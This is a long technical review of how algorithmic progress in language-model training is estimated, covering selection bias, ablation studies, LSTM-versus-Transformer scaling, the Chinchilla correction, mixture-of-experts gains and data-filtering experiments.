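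Post-training is the largest gap in the data. Companies publish little about how much compute it takes, so most databases count mainly pre-training, while benchmark scores reflect both. Suppose a new model used 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and the same again for post-training. An analyst who counts only pre-training would make the model look twice as efficient as it was. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also use more compute for each answer, so part of the apparent saving in training compute is instead used when the model runs. On the other hand, studies of text-prediction loss, such as that of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, miss post-training gains altogether.

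The few figures for post-training are rough. Epoch AI cites Anthropic's informal estimate of 3x a year, which came without reasoning, and a finding that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics benchmarks by as much as if they had used about 10 times more compute. If post-training did speed up progress after 2023, some of the difference between the older estimate of 3x and the newer estimates of 6x to 20x may be real. But the newer studies also changed how they measured capability and calculated progress, so there is no way to tell how much of the difference is due to faster progress.

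Distillation is a less convincing explanation for the higher figures than it might seem. Ho, Denain and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled, and adding them back lowered the estimate only from 6x to 5x. But developers often do not say whether they distilled a model, so some distilled models may remain in the set meant to exclude them.

### Selection bias

A scaling law with a time term assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. But some are ahead, and a developer may choose how much compute to use partly based on how good its methods are. Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (August 2025) shows that this can bias the estimate of algorithmic progress in either direction, even with perfect records.

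An invented example shows the size of the effect. One developer's methods are always twice as good as the other's, and both developers double their efficiency every year, so true software progress is 2x a year. A model's score is the number of times its effective compute has doubled from 1 unit. The developer with weaker methods makes up for them by using four times the compute.

| Year | Methods | Compute | Multiplier | Effective compute | Score |
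|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stronger | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | weaker | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | stronger | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | weaker | 16 | 2 | 32 | 5 |

An analyst sees each model's year, compute and score, but not the multiplier. Within each year, a model with two more doublings of compute scores one point higher, so each doubling appears to add half a point, when it actually adds a whole point. At 4 units of compute, the score rises from 2 to 4 between the two years. At half a point per doubling, that gain equals four doublings of compute, so the analyst reports software progress of 2^4, or 16x a year. The analyst's formula fits all four models exactly, so the analyst can't detect the mistake from the fit.

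In another case, the developer with the stronger methods has the larger budgets. In the first year, it scores 3 with 4 units of compute and its rival scores 0 with 1 unit. In the second year, it scores 6 with 16 units and its rival scores 3 with 4 units. A doubling of compute now seems to be worth 1.5 points, and a model with 4 units scores 3 in both years, so the analyst concludes that there was no software progress.

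Whitfill proves the general result that, under mild conditions, the estimate of progress is too low if developers with better methods use more data or compute, and usually too high if they use less. Either is plausible, because a company with good engineers may be good at both methods and data collection, while a company that already leads may see no need for a larger training run. In simulations with the actual dates and dataset sizes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, true progress of 45 percent a year was estimated at 16.5 percent when the correlation between methods and data was 0.5, and at 93 percent when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns that these numbers depend on how much methods are assumed to vary between companies.

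Whitfill also makes a first attempt to measure the bias. Experiments that hold the method fixed put the exponent for data, β, at about 0.37, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated about 0.04. The growth rate is a yearly improvement divided by β, so if β were nine times too small, the growth rate would be nine times too large. Because growth is exponential, dividing the rate by nine would reduce 3x a year to about 1.13x. Ho calls the objection potentially "quite devastating."

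However, the two exponents measure slightly different things. The 0.37 applies only to the part of the loss above the floor E. Most of the formulas that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried have no floor, and a curve without one needs a smaller exponent to fit the same losses. Leaving out the floor also shrinks the yearly improvement in the numerator, so much of the error may cancel out. The team reports that adding a floor did not change their halving times in practice, and they attribute the low exponent partly to the sizes of the models in their data. The factor of nine is therefore best read as a sign that the problem could be large, and Whitfill offers it only as a first-pass argument. A direct way to avoid the bias is to run experiments in which the researcher, rather than the company, decides how much compute each method gets.

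### What prices add

Companies that don't disclose their training compute still publish the prices of their models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5x to 10x a year for leading models. Part of that fall came from cheaper chips and from competition reducing profit margins, rather than from better software. To separate out these effects, the study looked at open models, which any company can host, and adjusted for the fall in hardware prices. The remaining price drop was about 3x a year, according to the passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

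The study measures the cost of a whole benchmark run, which matters because newer reasoning models write far more tokens per answer. Prices per token have fallen much faster than the cost of a run, and Scher's calculation using those prices gives a median of 37x a year. But if the price per token falls to a fortieth and a user needs ten times as many tokens, the total cost falls only by a factor of 4.

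Price data give a check that does not depend on guesses about training compute, but they reflect the cost of running a model, not of training it. If developers train small models for longer than the 20-token rule recommends, prices can fall while the compute needed for training rises. The 3x from prices concerns running models, the 3x from text-prediction loss covers only pre-training, and Dario Amodei's guess of about 4x a year is one executive's opinion, so the three figures do not confirm a single number.

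### Poor measurement and uneven progress

Measurement error alone can produce an interval as wide as 2x to 50x, so such an interval does not show that software progress comes in bursts. Suppose software improves by exactly 3x a year, and an analyst compares two equally capable models released four months apart. The second needs 1.44 times less compute. If each compute estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, the measured ratio could be anything from 0.36 to 5.8. As a yearly rate, that range becomes 0.05x (a twentyfold decline) to 192x. With a full year between the models, the same errors would give 0.75x to 12x.

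The statistical models are also badly suited to detecting bursts of progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed a constant growth rate, so a year without progress followed by a year of rapid progress would look much the same as two average years. They separately tested whether the rate had changed at the start of any year from 2016 to 2020. Progress looked much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but the differences were small for the other dates, and the team found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up. With so few released models to compare, the test could easily have missed a smaller speed-up.

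Hernandez and Brown's measurements are more precise, and the progress they show looks fairly steady. The compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 25-fold by 2018, an average of 1.7x a year, and it fell another 1.8x in 2019, for a total of 44-fold. Progress may still have come in jumps, because these are only two figures for one image task, and the six-year average would hide any jumps before 2018.

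Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the best available capability among recent language models grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. But when they ran the same search on artificial data that contained no such change, they still found one in 38 percent of cases, on average. A real acceleration would also not show that software progress had become less steady, because capability rises with compute as well as software.

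## Experiments on model design and training methods

Controlled experiments avoid the selection bias that Whitfill describes. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT used them to test some of the best-known changes in language-model design up to 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. In small models, they found less than a hundredth of that gain. They attribute most of the rest to two changes that save more compute in larger training runs.

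### Swapping one component at a time

An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. Gundlach and colleagues started from a modern Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Theirs had only 3.6 million parameters and was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which takes about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP, some 300 billion times less than the training of Grok 4. They replaced one component with an older version, retuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), and compared how much compute each version of the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of half a percent. They chose such a poor result because every version could reach it.

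| Change | What the component does | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GeLU to SwiGLU | Non-linear function inside each layer | 1.17x |
| Sinusoidal to rotary encoding | Tells the model where each token stands | 1.44x |
| Normalisation after to before each layer | Keeps the numbers in the network in a stable range | 1.87x |
| LayerNorm to RMSNorm | A simpler form of normalisation | 1.09x |
| SGD to AdamW | Optimiser, which updates the parameters | 1.67x |
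| Older to newer learning-rate schedules | Changes the learning rate during training | under 1.05x |

No single change doubled efficiency, and the combined gain was smaller than the separate gains suggest. The team built a "Retro" Transformer with the older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains gives 3.55x, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro one. When the comparison also included the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an earlier type of network, the product was 21.7x and the measured gain was 7.9x.

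Gundlach and colleagues suggest that components in a finished design depend on each other. A Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, so a test that swaps only the engine exaggerates how much engines have improved. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The 1.33x comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, while individual training runs give 2.7x, much closer to the predicted 3.55x. For the whole step from LSTMs, individual runs give 5.9x, even further below 21.7x. Multiplying gains from separate papers will therefore probably overstate the total.

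The team then included rough figures from other research for changes it had not tested: 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens). Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76x, still 290 times less than 22,000x.

### LSTMs against Transformers

Before 2017, the leading design for language was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one token at a time and keeps a summary of what it has read in a fixed-size memory. The Transformer processes a whole passage at once and uses a mechanism called attention to let each token draw directly on every earlier one. Processing all the tokens together suits chips that do many calculations in parallel, but the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the passage's length.

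Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, all on the same text with the same tokeniser. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted the remainder, called the reducible loss, as a power law in compute. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. A larger exponent means loss falls faster as compute grows.

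The gap between LSTMs and modern Transformers widened even within this narrow range. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolating the curves to the compute that developers used in 2017 gives a gap of about 77x.

Other estimates for that period are similar. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues credit the Transformer with a 60x gain. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, used the translation results from the original Transformer paper. The smaller Transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP and did at least as well as an older system that used 7.7 × 10^19, a ratio of 23. The larger one used 2.3 × 10^19 and matched a combination of older models that used 1.2 × 10^21, a ratio of 52. Translation is a different task, and the older systems were not all LSTMs, but a gain of tens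 of times by 2017 looks plausible.

### Why a gain can grow with scale

Suppose the reducible loss is aC^−α for the old method and bC^−β for the new one, where a and b are constants. If the old method uses compute C, the new method reaches the same loss with a different amount, C_new:

b · C_new^−β = a · C^−α

Solving for C_new gives

C_new = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β)

The compute multiplier is C divided by C_new:

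multiplier = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the multiplier is the same for every run, so the gain is scale-invariant. If β is larger than α, the new method's curve is steeper and the horizontal distance between the curves grows with C.

If β is 1.2 times α, then 1 − α/β is 1/6, and every 1,000-fold rise in compute raises the multiplier by a factor of 1,000^(1/6), or about 3.2. A method with a 2x multiplier at 10^15 FLOP would have a multiplier of 6.3x at 10^18, 20x at 10^21 and 63x at 10^24, even if nobody improved it. Below about 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP, the old method would do better. With the fitted exponents for LSTMs and modern Transformers, 0.067 and 0.093, a 1,000-fold rise in compute raises the multiplier by a factor of about 6.9.

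In these formulas, C is the compute used by the old method. If C is instead the new method's compute, the exponent becomes β/α − 1. In the example, that exponent is 0.2, so a 1,000-fold increase in compute raises the multiplier by a factor of 4.0. This choice of baseline matters much more over long extrapolations.

### The Chinchilla correction

Switching from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling rule to Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 rule also saved more compute in larger runs, though neither rule changed the network's design. Under the 2020 rule, model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of training text as C^0.27, where C is compute, while under the 2022 rule both grow at the same rate.

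According to later studies that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the 2020 experiments went wrong for three reasons. The models were small. The warm-up, in which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted 3,000 steps in every run, so it took up a larger share of short runs than of long ones. The parameter count left out the embedding table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers.

The embedding table makes up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one. A network with 12 layers of width 768 has 39 million parameters in the table and 85 million outside it. One with 48 layers of width 1,600 has 80 million in the table and 1.47 billion outside it. The larger network has 12.6 times as many parameters in total, but 17 times as many when the table is excluded. Leaving out the table therefore made the best model size seem to rise faster with compute than it does.

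To find what the mistake cost, Gundlach and colleagues took Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula as correct. They calculated the loss that the 2020 rule would produce with a given budget, and then the compute that a correctly balanced run would need for the same loss. Their formula gives these values:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from correcting the balance |
|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.0x |
| 10^20 | 1.2x |
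| 10^21 | 1.8x |
| 10^22 | 3.4x |
| 10^23 | 7.3x |
| 10^24 | 18x |

Near 10^19 FLOP, both rules give nearly the same model, so the error made almost no difference. At 10^23 FLOP, the 2020 rule gives about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens, or a third of a token per parameter, while the corrected rule gives about 20. Steven Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the correction took until 2022 because the mistake did little harm until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

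The table probably overstates what developers gained, because they did not all follow the 2020 rule. For Gopher's budget of about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the rule gives about 720 billion parameters and 115 billion tokens, but DeepMind trained a model less than half that size on more than twice as much text. By the same loss formula, a model that strictly followed the rule would have used about 13 times the compute needed for the loss it achieved, while Gopher used about 4 times the compute needed for its loss. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which recipe many developers used.

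### The total for 2023

By 2023 the trend in compute for notable models had reached about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Extending their curves to that point, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360x over an LSTM:

| Source of the gain | Multiplier at 2023 compute | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer with the 2020 rule | 352x | 72% |
| Correcting the balance of size and text | 3.7x | 16% |
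| Everything else | 2.6x | 12% |

"Everything else" consists of the gains from the component changes, reduced to allow for their overlap, and the assumed 2x for mixture-of-experts designs. The team never trained a Transformer with the 2020 balance. It compared LSTMs with well-balanced Retro Transformers, found a gain of about 1,309x, and divided that by the calculated 3.7x. An error in the 3.7x would change how the gain is split between the first two rows, but not the total.

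The total is equivalent to 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with 2.8x in the estimate the team was trying to explain. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained, which the team thinks could come from better data, better tokenisers, many small innovations or errors in its own exponents.

Most of the gain would not have appeared without larger training runs. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate only about 20x progress over the whole period, less than the 32x they attribute to ten years of Moore's law, the long-run improvement in chips. An earlier draft extended the calculation to 2025 and estimated 21,400x, a figure Forethought quotes, but only 155x with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. So part of what looks like steady software progress may be the steady growth of compute, which kept increasing the value of a method researchers had already found.

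### Testing the extrapolation

By the 6ND rule, the largest Transformer in the scaling runs used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure is an extrapolation to roughly 60,000 times that compute. The figure depends mainly on the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents, which is only 0.026. When Gundlach and colleagues made this difference 25 percent smaller or larger and kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. This range includes the 22,000x that they set out to explain, but it is so wide that the rough agreement is only weak support for their estimate. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain throughout the range.

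The result depends about as much on which model's compute is held fixed. With the published, rounded constants, an LSTM would need about 1,400 times more compute to match a well-balanced Retro Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. If the LSTM uses 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP instead, the Transformer can match it with about 230 times less. The paper's 1,309x figure corresponds to the first comparison. Nobody has trained an LSTM large enough to check either estimate.

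The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs. To make the comparison fairer, they removed dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, because it made the LSTM worse. They also checked that a two-layer version did worse than their one-layer version at every size. But they trained on passages of only 128 tokens and could not search for the best settings at every size. A better training setup could make the LSTM curve steeper and greatly reduce the 352x figure.

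Exponents also vary between studies by more than the 0.026 at issue. Another team found 0.092 to 0.106 for Transformers with the same tokeniser and slightly different text, and Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 with a different tokeniser and different data. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs on the same text, so much of this variation should affect both curves, but the difference between them might not stay the same.

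Even the component changes may not be perfectly scale-invariant. The team treats the Retro Transformer's exponent of 0.089 and the modern Transformer's 0.093 as practically equal, but the difference would raise the multiplier by a factor of about 1.6 between 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP.

The study also ends in 2023 and leaves out reasoning models and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers. Forethought thinks the benefit of reinforcement learning probably grows with scale too, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reward it. However, Forethought knows of no experiment that measures this cleanly.

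### Growth that depends on the reference

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a developer trained one Transformer a year with the same mixture-of-experts design, using 4.1 times more compute each time, its compute multiplier relative to LSTMs would rise 63 percent a year, because LSTMs fall further behind as training runs grow. They assume a constant multiplier of 2 relative to a dense Transformer, in which every token passes through all the parameters, so that multiplier would not grow. After five years, the measured efficiency gain would be 11-fold relative to LSTMs and zero relative to the dense Transformer, although the developer had not changed its method.

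A forecast that software efficiency will keep growing 3x a year could be correct relative to a method from 2012 without implying any improvement over today's methods. A frontier developer needs a comparison with its current method, which it would otherwise use in its next training run.

The zero is only as reliable as the assumption of a constant 2x, and newer research on mixture-of-experts models contradicts it.

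### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of the large blocks in a Transformer with many separate networks, called experts. A small component called a router sends each token to a few of them. The model can therefore have far more parameters without performing more operations per token. Only the parameters that a token passes through, called active parameters, count towards training compute.

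Gundlach and colleagues based their 2x estimate for mixture-of-experts on earlier comparisons, most of which found a gain of about 2x or less. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models to measure how the gain depends on the design and the compute budget. The gain rose with compute and as each token used a smaller share of the experts. Their formula predicts a gain of more than 7x at 10^22 FLOP for a model that activates about 3 percent of its experts for each token. To test this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters out of 17.5 billion and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute.

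*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) found even larger gains from dividing the experts into smaller ones, which allows a more precise match between experts and tokens. It estimates gains of 20x at 10^20 FLOP and more than 40x beyond 10^25. The paper's largest runs used less than 10^20 FLOP, so the 40x figure is a distant extrapolation. Tian and colleagues' figure is better supported because they trained a pair of models close to the scale their prediction was for.

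Both studies imply that the gain grows slowly with compute. In Krajewski and colleagues' estimates, it doubles as compute rises 100,000-fold, or grows about 15 percent for each tenfold rise. Tian and colleagues' formula implies about 26 percent per tenfold rise. If compute grows 4.1x a year, the advantage of an unchanged mixture-of-experts design over dense Transformers would therefore grow 9 to 15 percent a year. A theoretical study, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), describes conditions in which extra experts mainly change the constants of the scaling law rather than its exponents. Under those conditions, the gain would be the same at every scale, which is fairly close to the slow growth in the other two studies.

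In an earlier study, *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022), Clark and colleagues tested three ways of routing tokens and found that each helped less as the model grew. They predicted that routing would stop helping at 937 billion parameters for the best method and at about 84 billion for the other two. But they had trained every model on 130 billion tokens, too little text for the larger ones, and they warned that the cut-offs would probably rise with more text. When Krajewski and colleagues increased the amount of text with model size and changed the size of the experts, the advantage of routing increased as the model grew.

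A forecaster in 2022 who fitted a curve closely to good data would therefore have expected a major method to lose its value at the frontier. The curve was accurate for the experiments, but they held fixed something that developers later changed.

### A test at two model sizes

Sanderson and colleagues divide methods into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs. To test this division, they trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. They compared how many steps each variant and the baseline needed to reach the same loss.

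| Change | Their classification | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| FlashAttention | independent | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary encoding | independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Last three together | independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |

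The first two methods do worse than the baseline in the small model and nearly match it in the larger one, which the team takes to support its classification. But the supposedly independent gains also fell, from a combined 3.5x to 1.8x, when the model roughly doubled in size. If that decline continued, little would remain in a large model. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and all the runs stopped at about a twelfth of the steps the team says a full-size model needs.

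Some of the figures also contradict each other. In the larger model, multi-query attention and sparse attention both reached a lower loss than the baseline within the 50,000 steps. Under the paper's definition, their multipliers should therefore be at least 1, but the paper reports 0.93 and 0.96.

In a guest post about the study for Epoch AI's newsletter, team member Henry Josephson argued that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A reader disputed this, replying that researchers first developed the Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention with around 10^19 FLOP or less, about one ten-millionth of the compute used in recent frontier runs. Sanderson and colleagues' own figures for the first Transformers, 3.3 × 10^18 and 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, support the objection, as does the 7.9x advantage of Transformers over LSTMs that Gundlach and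 colleagues measured in tiny models.

The reply also objects that multi-query attention is a poor test case. Its purpose is to save memory when a finished model generates text, and in the paper that introduced it, the time per generated token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. Comparing training loss does not capture this benefit. A gain that grows with scale may still be predictable, because a developer can measure the growth at several small sizes and extrapolate it. These experiments do not test whether such extrapolations work for real training runs.

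The experiments give inconsistent estimates of small multipliers. For rotary encoding, Gundlach and colleagues measured 1.44x and cite another study that found 1.1x to 1.3x, while Sanderson and colleagues derived 1.7x from published results and measured 1.87x and 1.35x themselves. Differences in model size and passage length may explain much of the variation. FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes by moving data more efficiently within the chip, so its benefit is better utilisation rather than fewer FLOP.

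### Progress since 2018

A developer planning its next run cannot gain again from the Transformer or the Chinchilla correction. Byrnes estimates that all other improvements to the core learning method raised training efficiency by perhaps 10x from 2018 to early 2026, or about 30 percent a year. He allows about 3x for mixture of experts, including the refinements in DeepSeek-V3, less than 1.5x for five other changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and 2x for methods their study left out, which multiply to about 9x. The estimate excludes better data, methods for handling long passages, and post-training.

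These numbers are informed guesses. Byrnes's first version put the gain at only 3x to 5x, until readers' comments led him to raise it.

As a check, Byrnes compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent small model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. He suggests that cheaper hardware contributed 6x, better learning methods 5x, faster code 2.5x and better data 8x, but he chose these factors to fit the total, and other combinations would fit equally well. The example shows only that a very large fall in cost is compatible with a modest improvement in the learning method.

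His total depends most on the mixture-of-experts figure. If the gain at 10^22 FLOP is 7x, as Tian and colleagues found, rather than 3x, the same calculation gives about 21x since 2018, or 46 percent a year.

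## Experiments on training data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text and relied on other research for a rough estimate of the gain from better datasets, 3x. Experiments that vary the data suggest a larger gain, at least for small models. The size of the gain depends on the test, the amount of compute and the dataset used for comparison.

Training on a useless token takes as much compute as training on a useful one. If half of a dataset is advertising and repeated pages from which the model learns nothing, removing that half gives the same result with half the compute, a multiplier of 2. Developers can also replace weak text with text from which the model learns more per token, or add material on skills that the old data hardly covered.

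### Data against training recipes

In 2025 Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls this the best argument he knows for that view. Millidge's clearest example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 of 2023 but performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's data, which is more plentiful and much closer to the tasks that benchmarks measure. The comparison does not fully separate the effect of data from that of compute, because training on more data also takes more compute. Millidge also says that he is arguing from experience and has no detailed evidence.

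He proposed training a 2022 design and a 2025 design on data from each of those years, with compute held fixed, to see whether the change in design or the change in data mattered more. He expected the data to matter much more.

A team ran much the same test in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public training recipe (the architecture, optimiser, starting values and learning-rate schedule) and a public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, a fully open model. The earliest collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users recommended. The latest was UltraFineWeb, which a trained classifier selected from a far larger web crawl. The team trained models using different combinations of recipe and collection, with budgets of 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests,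 most of them multiple-choice.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 1.51x | 12.0x |
| Newer recipe | 1.24x | 3.7x |
| Both | 1.57x | about 15x |

On a logarithmic scale, newer data account for about two thirds of the two separate gains combined. But the separate gains do not multiply, since their product is 44x and the joint rate of 1.57x a year compounds to only about 15x, not much more than the gain from newer data alone.

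This can be consistent with another of the team's results, that gains from data and recipes hardly interact. When the team gave each recipe and each collection a fixed number of points and added them up, the sums explained 88 percent of the variation in test scores. Points can add up even when compute multipliers do not multiply, because the conversion from points to compute depends on how steeply scores rise with compute. Suppose newer data add 6 points, a newer recipe adds 3, and both together add 9. If doubling the compute adds 1.5 points, the separate gains equal four doublings (16x) and two doublings (4x). If doubling the compute adds 2.25 points for the model with both improvements, its 9-point gain equals four doublings, or 16x, rather than the 64x that multiplying the separate gains would give.

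That example shows only that the results are compatible. The additive fit also used one run per combination, at 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and the unexplained 12 percent could include a real interaction between the newest data and the newest recipe. For a forecast of total progress, the joint figure is safer than the product of the separate figures because it comes from a model with both improvements.

Two of the newer choices did worse than older ones. The Pile, a 2020 collection from 22 sources including medical papers, code, patents and court opinions, did much worse than OpenWebText. Most of the OLMES questions concern ordinary English prose, so the specialised text probably helped little. The team expects The Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs because it is much bigger. The recipe of GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022, did better than GPT-2's at smaller budgets but worse at 10^19 FLOP.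 The GPT-NeoX recipe still had a lower loss on held-out text, so the reversal may be noise in the test scores.

The experiment supports Millidge's claim for public data and small models. It tested only pre-training on existing collections, so it does not cover the kinds of data he stressed most, such as synthetic problems and expert demonstrations. The team also points out that better recipes not only saved compute but also kept large runs stable and affordable, a benefit that small runs cannot show.

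### Filtering, deduplication and mixing

Most public text collections start from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested how best to turn it into training data. They assembled a pool of 240 trillion tokens and fixed the training recipe, so that only the dataset could change the result. They ran 416 experiments with compute budgets of 2 × 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP. Their main measure was the average score on 22 tests, scaled so that 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect score.

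The steps of preparing the data had very different effects:

- **Text extraction** separates the article on a web page from menus and code. Two better extraction programs raised the score from 20.7 to more than 24, compared with the plain text that Common Crawl supplies.
- **Filtering** removes pages that a rule or a small model rates as poor. The best filter, a simple word-based classifier, raised the score from 27.5 to 30.2.
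- **Mixing** adds sources such as Wikipedia, books and code. This helped weaker web datasets by 1.4 to 2.2 points but lowered the score of the best one by 1.2.

The classifier learned to recognise good text from examples, and the choice of examples mattered as much as any other step. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the selected text scored 35.7 when the examples were Wikipedia articles, and 41.0 when they were written answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Human judgements of quality helped little in finding good training text.

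Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, can also save compute. *DataComp-LM* found that two different methods of deduplication worked about equally well. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) measured the benefit for a small language model specialised in manufacturing. With duplicates removed, the model reached the same score in 35 percent fewer training steps, a multiplier of about 1.5. The net energy saving was still 33 percent after counting the energy used for deduplication.

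Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on their best dataset, DCLM-Baseline, plus some code and mathematics. It scored 64 percent on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66 percent with 6.6 times as much compute. Part of that ratio is due to the length of Meta's training run rather than data quality. Meta used 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter, and at that point extra text adds little to a small model. A fairer comparison is between two models that Li and colleagues trained themselves. The one trained on 140 billion tokens from their dataset was slightly better than the one trained on 280 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection of educational web pages, so the multiplier over a good existing dataset was a little more than 2.

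### Choosing data to suit the test

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) shows how much a data multiplier depends on the test. The team selected web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions:

1. Convert the questions and a sample of 10 million pages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
2. Score each page by how closely it matches any one question.
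3. Train a fast classifier to predict these scores for the whole collection.
4. Keep the pages that make up the top 10 percent of the text.

The researchers used each benchmark's practice questions where these existed and kept the test questions for scoring. They fitted scaling curves to more than 500 models, with budgets from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP. On ten common benchmarks, their method had a compute multiplier of 1.8 over the DCLM-Baseline filter and 4.7 over no filter. With Nemotron-CC, another data collection, the multiplier was 2.5 to 2.8 over the best filters and 4.7 over no filter.

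The average of 4.7 hides a wide range across individual tests on Nemotron-CC:

| Test | Subject | Multiplier over no filter |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | School science | 10.4x |
| PIQA | Everyday physical knowledge | 9.5x |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 5.2x |
| WebQuestions | Short factual questions | 2.8x |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a word refers to | 1.8x |

The team suggests that selecting training data works best when the relevant knowledge is found in particular documents. A page about magnets helps a model answer a science question, while almost any text gives it practice in working out what "it" refers to.

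On 39 other benchmarks, the model trained on targeted data scored 44.2, while a model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 46.3. The targeted data's multiplier over DCLM-Baseline was therefore less than 1 on those benchmarks, compared with 1.8 on the ten it targeted. When the team instead selected pages to match the 39 benchmarks, the resulting model did about as well as the DCLM-Baseline model on the original ten. Selecting data for a wide range of tasks therefore seems to produce more general gains.

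These results support the objection that part of the measured progress in data is progress on benchmarks. That progress still has value, since a model that knows more school science has improved. But a developer who wants a model for other work could get much less than the published multiplier. Direct leakage of test questions seems to be a smaller problem. When Li and colleagues removed text that overlapped with MMLU questions, the model's MMLU score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7.

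More recent gains are similar in size. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) describes a method that chooses pages by which parts of an existing model they activate. It reports average multipliers of 1.27 to 2.42 over other methods, and up to 3.7 over random selection on one test.

### Larger runs and the limited stock of text

Filtering may matter less for large models, because they have enough parameters to learn from good text even when it comes mixed with junk. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found that the best share of text to keep rose from 3 percent at 10^20 FLOP to 30 percent at 10^23. The team summarised the trend as

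share kept (in percent) = 4 × 10^−5 × C^0.25

where C is training compute. If the trend continued, filtering would stop helping at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a tenth of what xAI used for Grok 4. The team cautions that a different curve may fit better near 100 percent.

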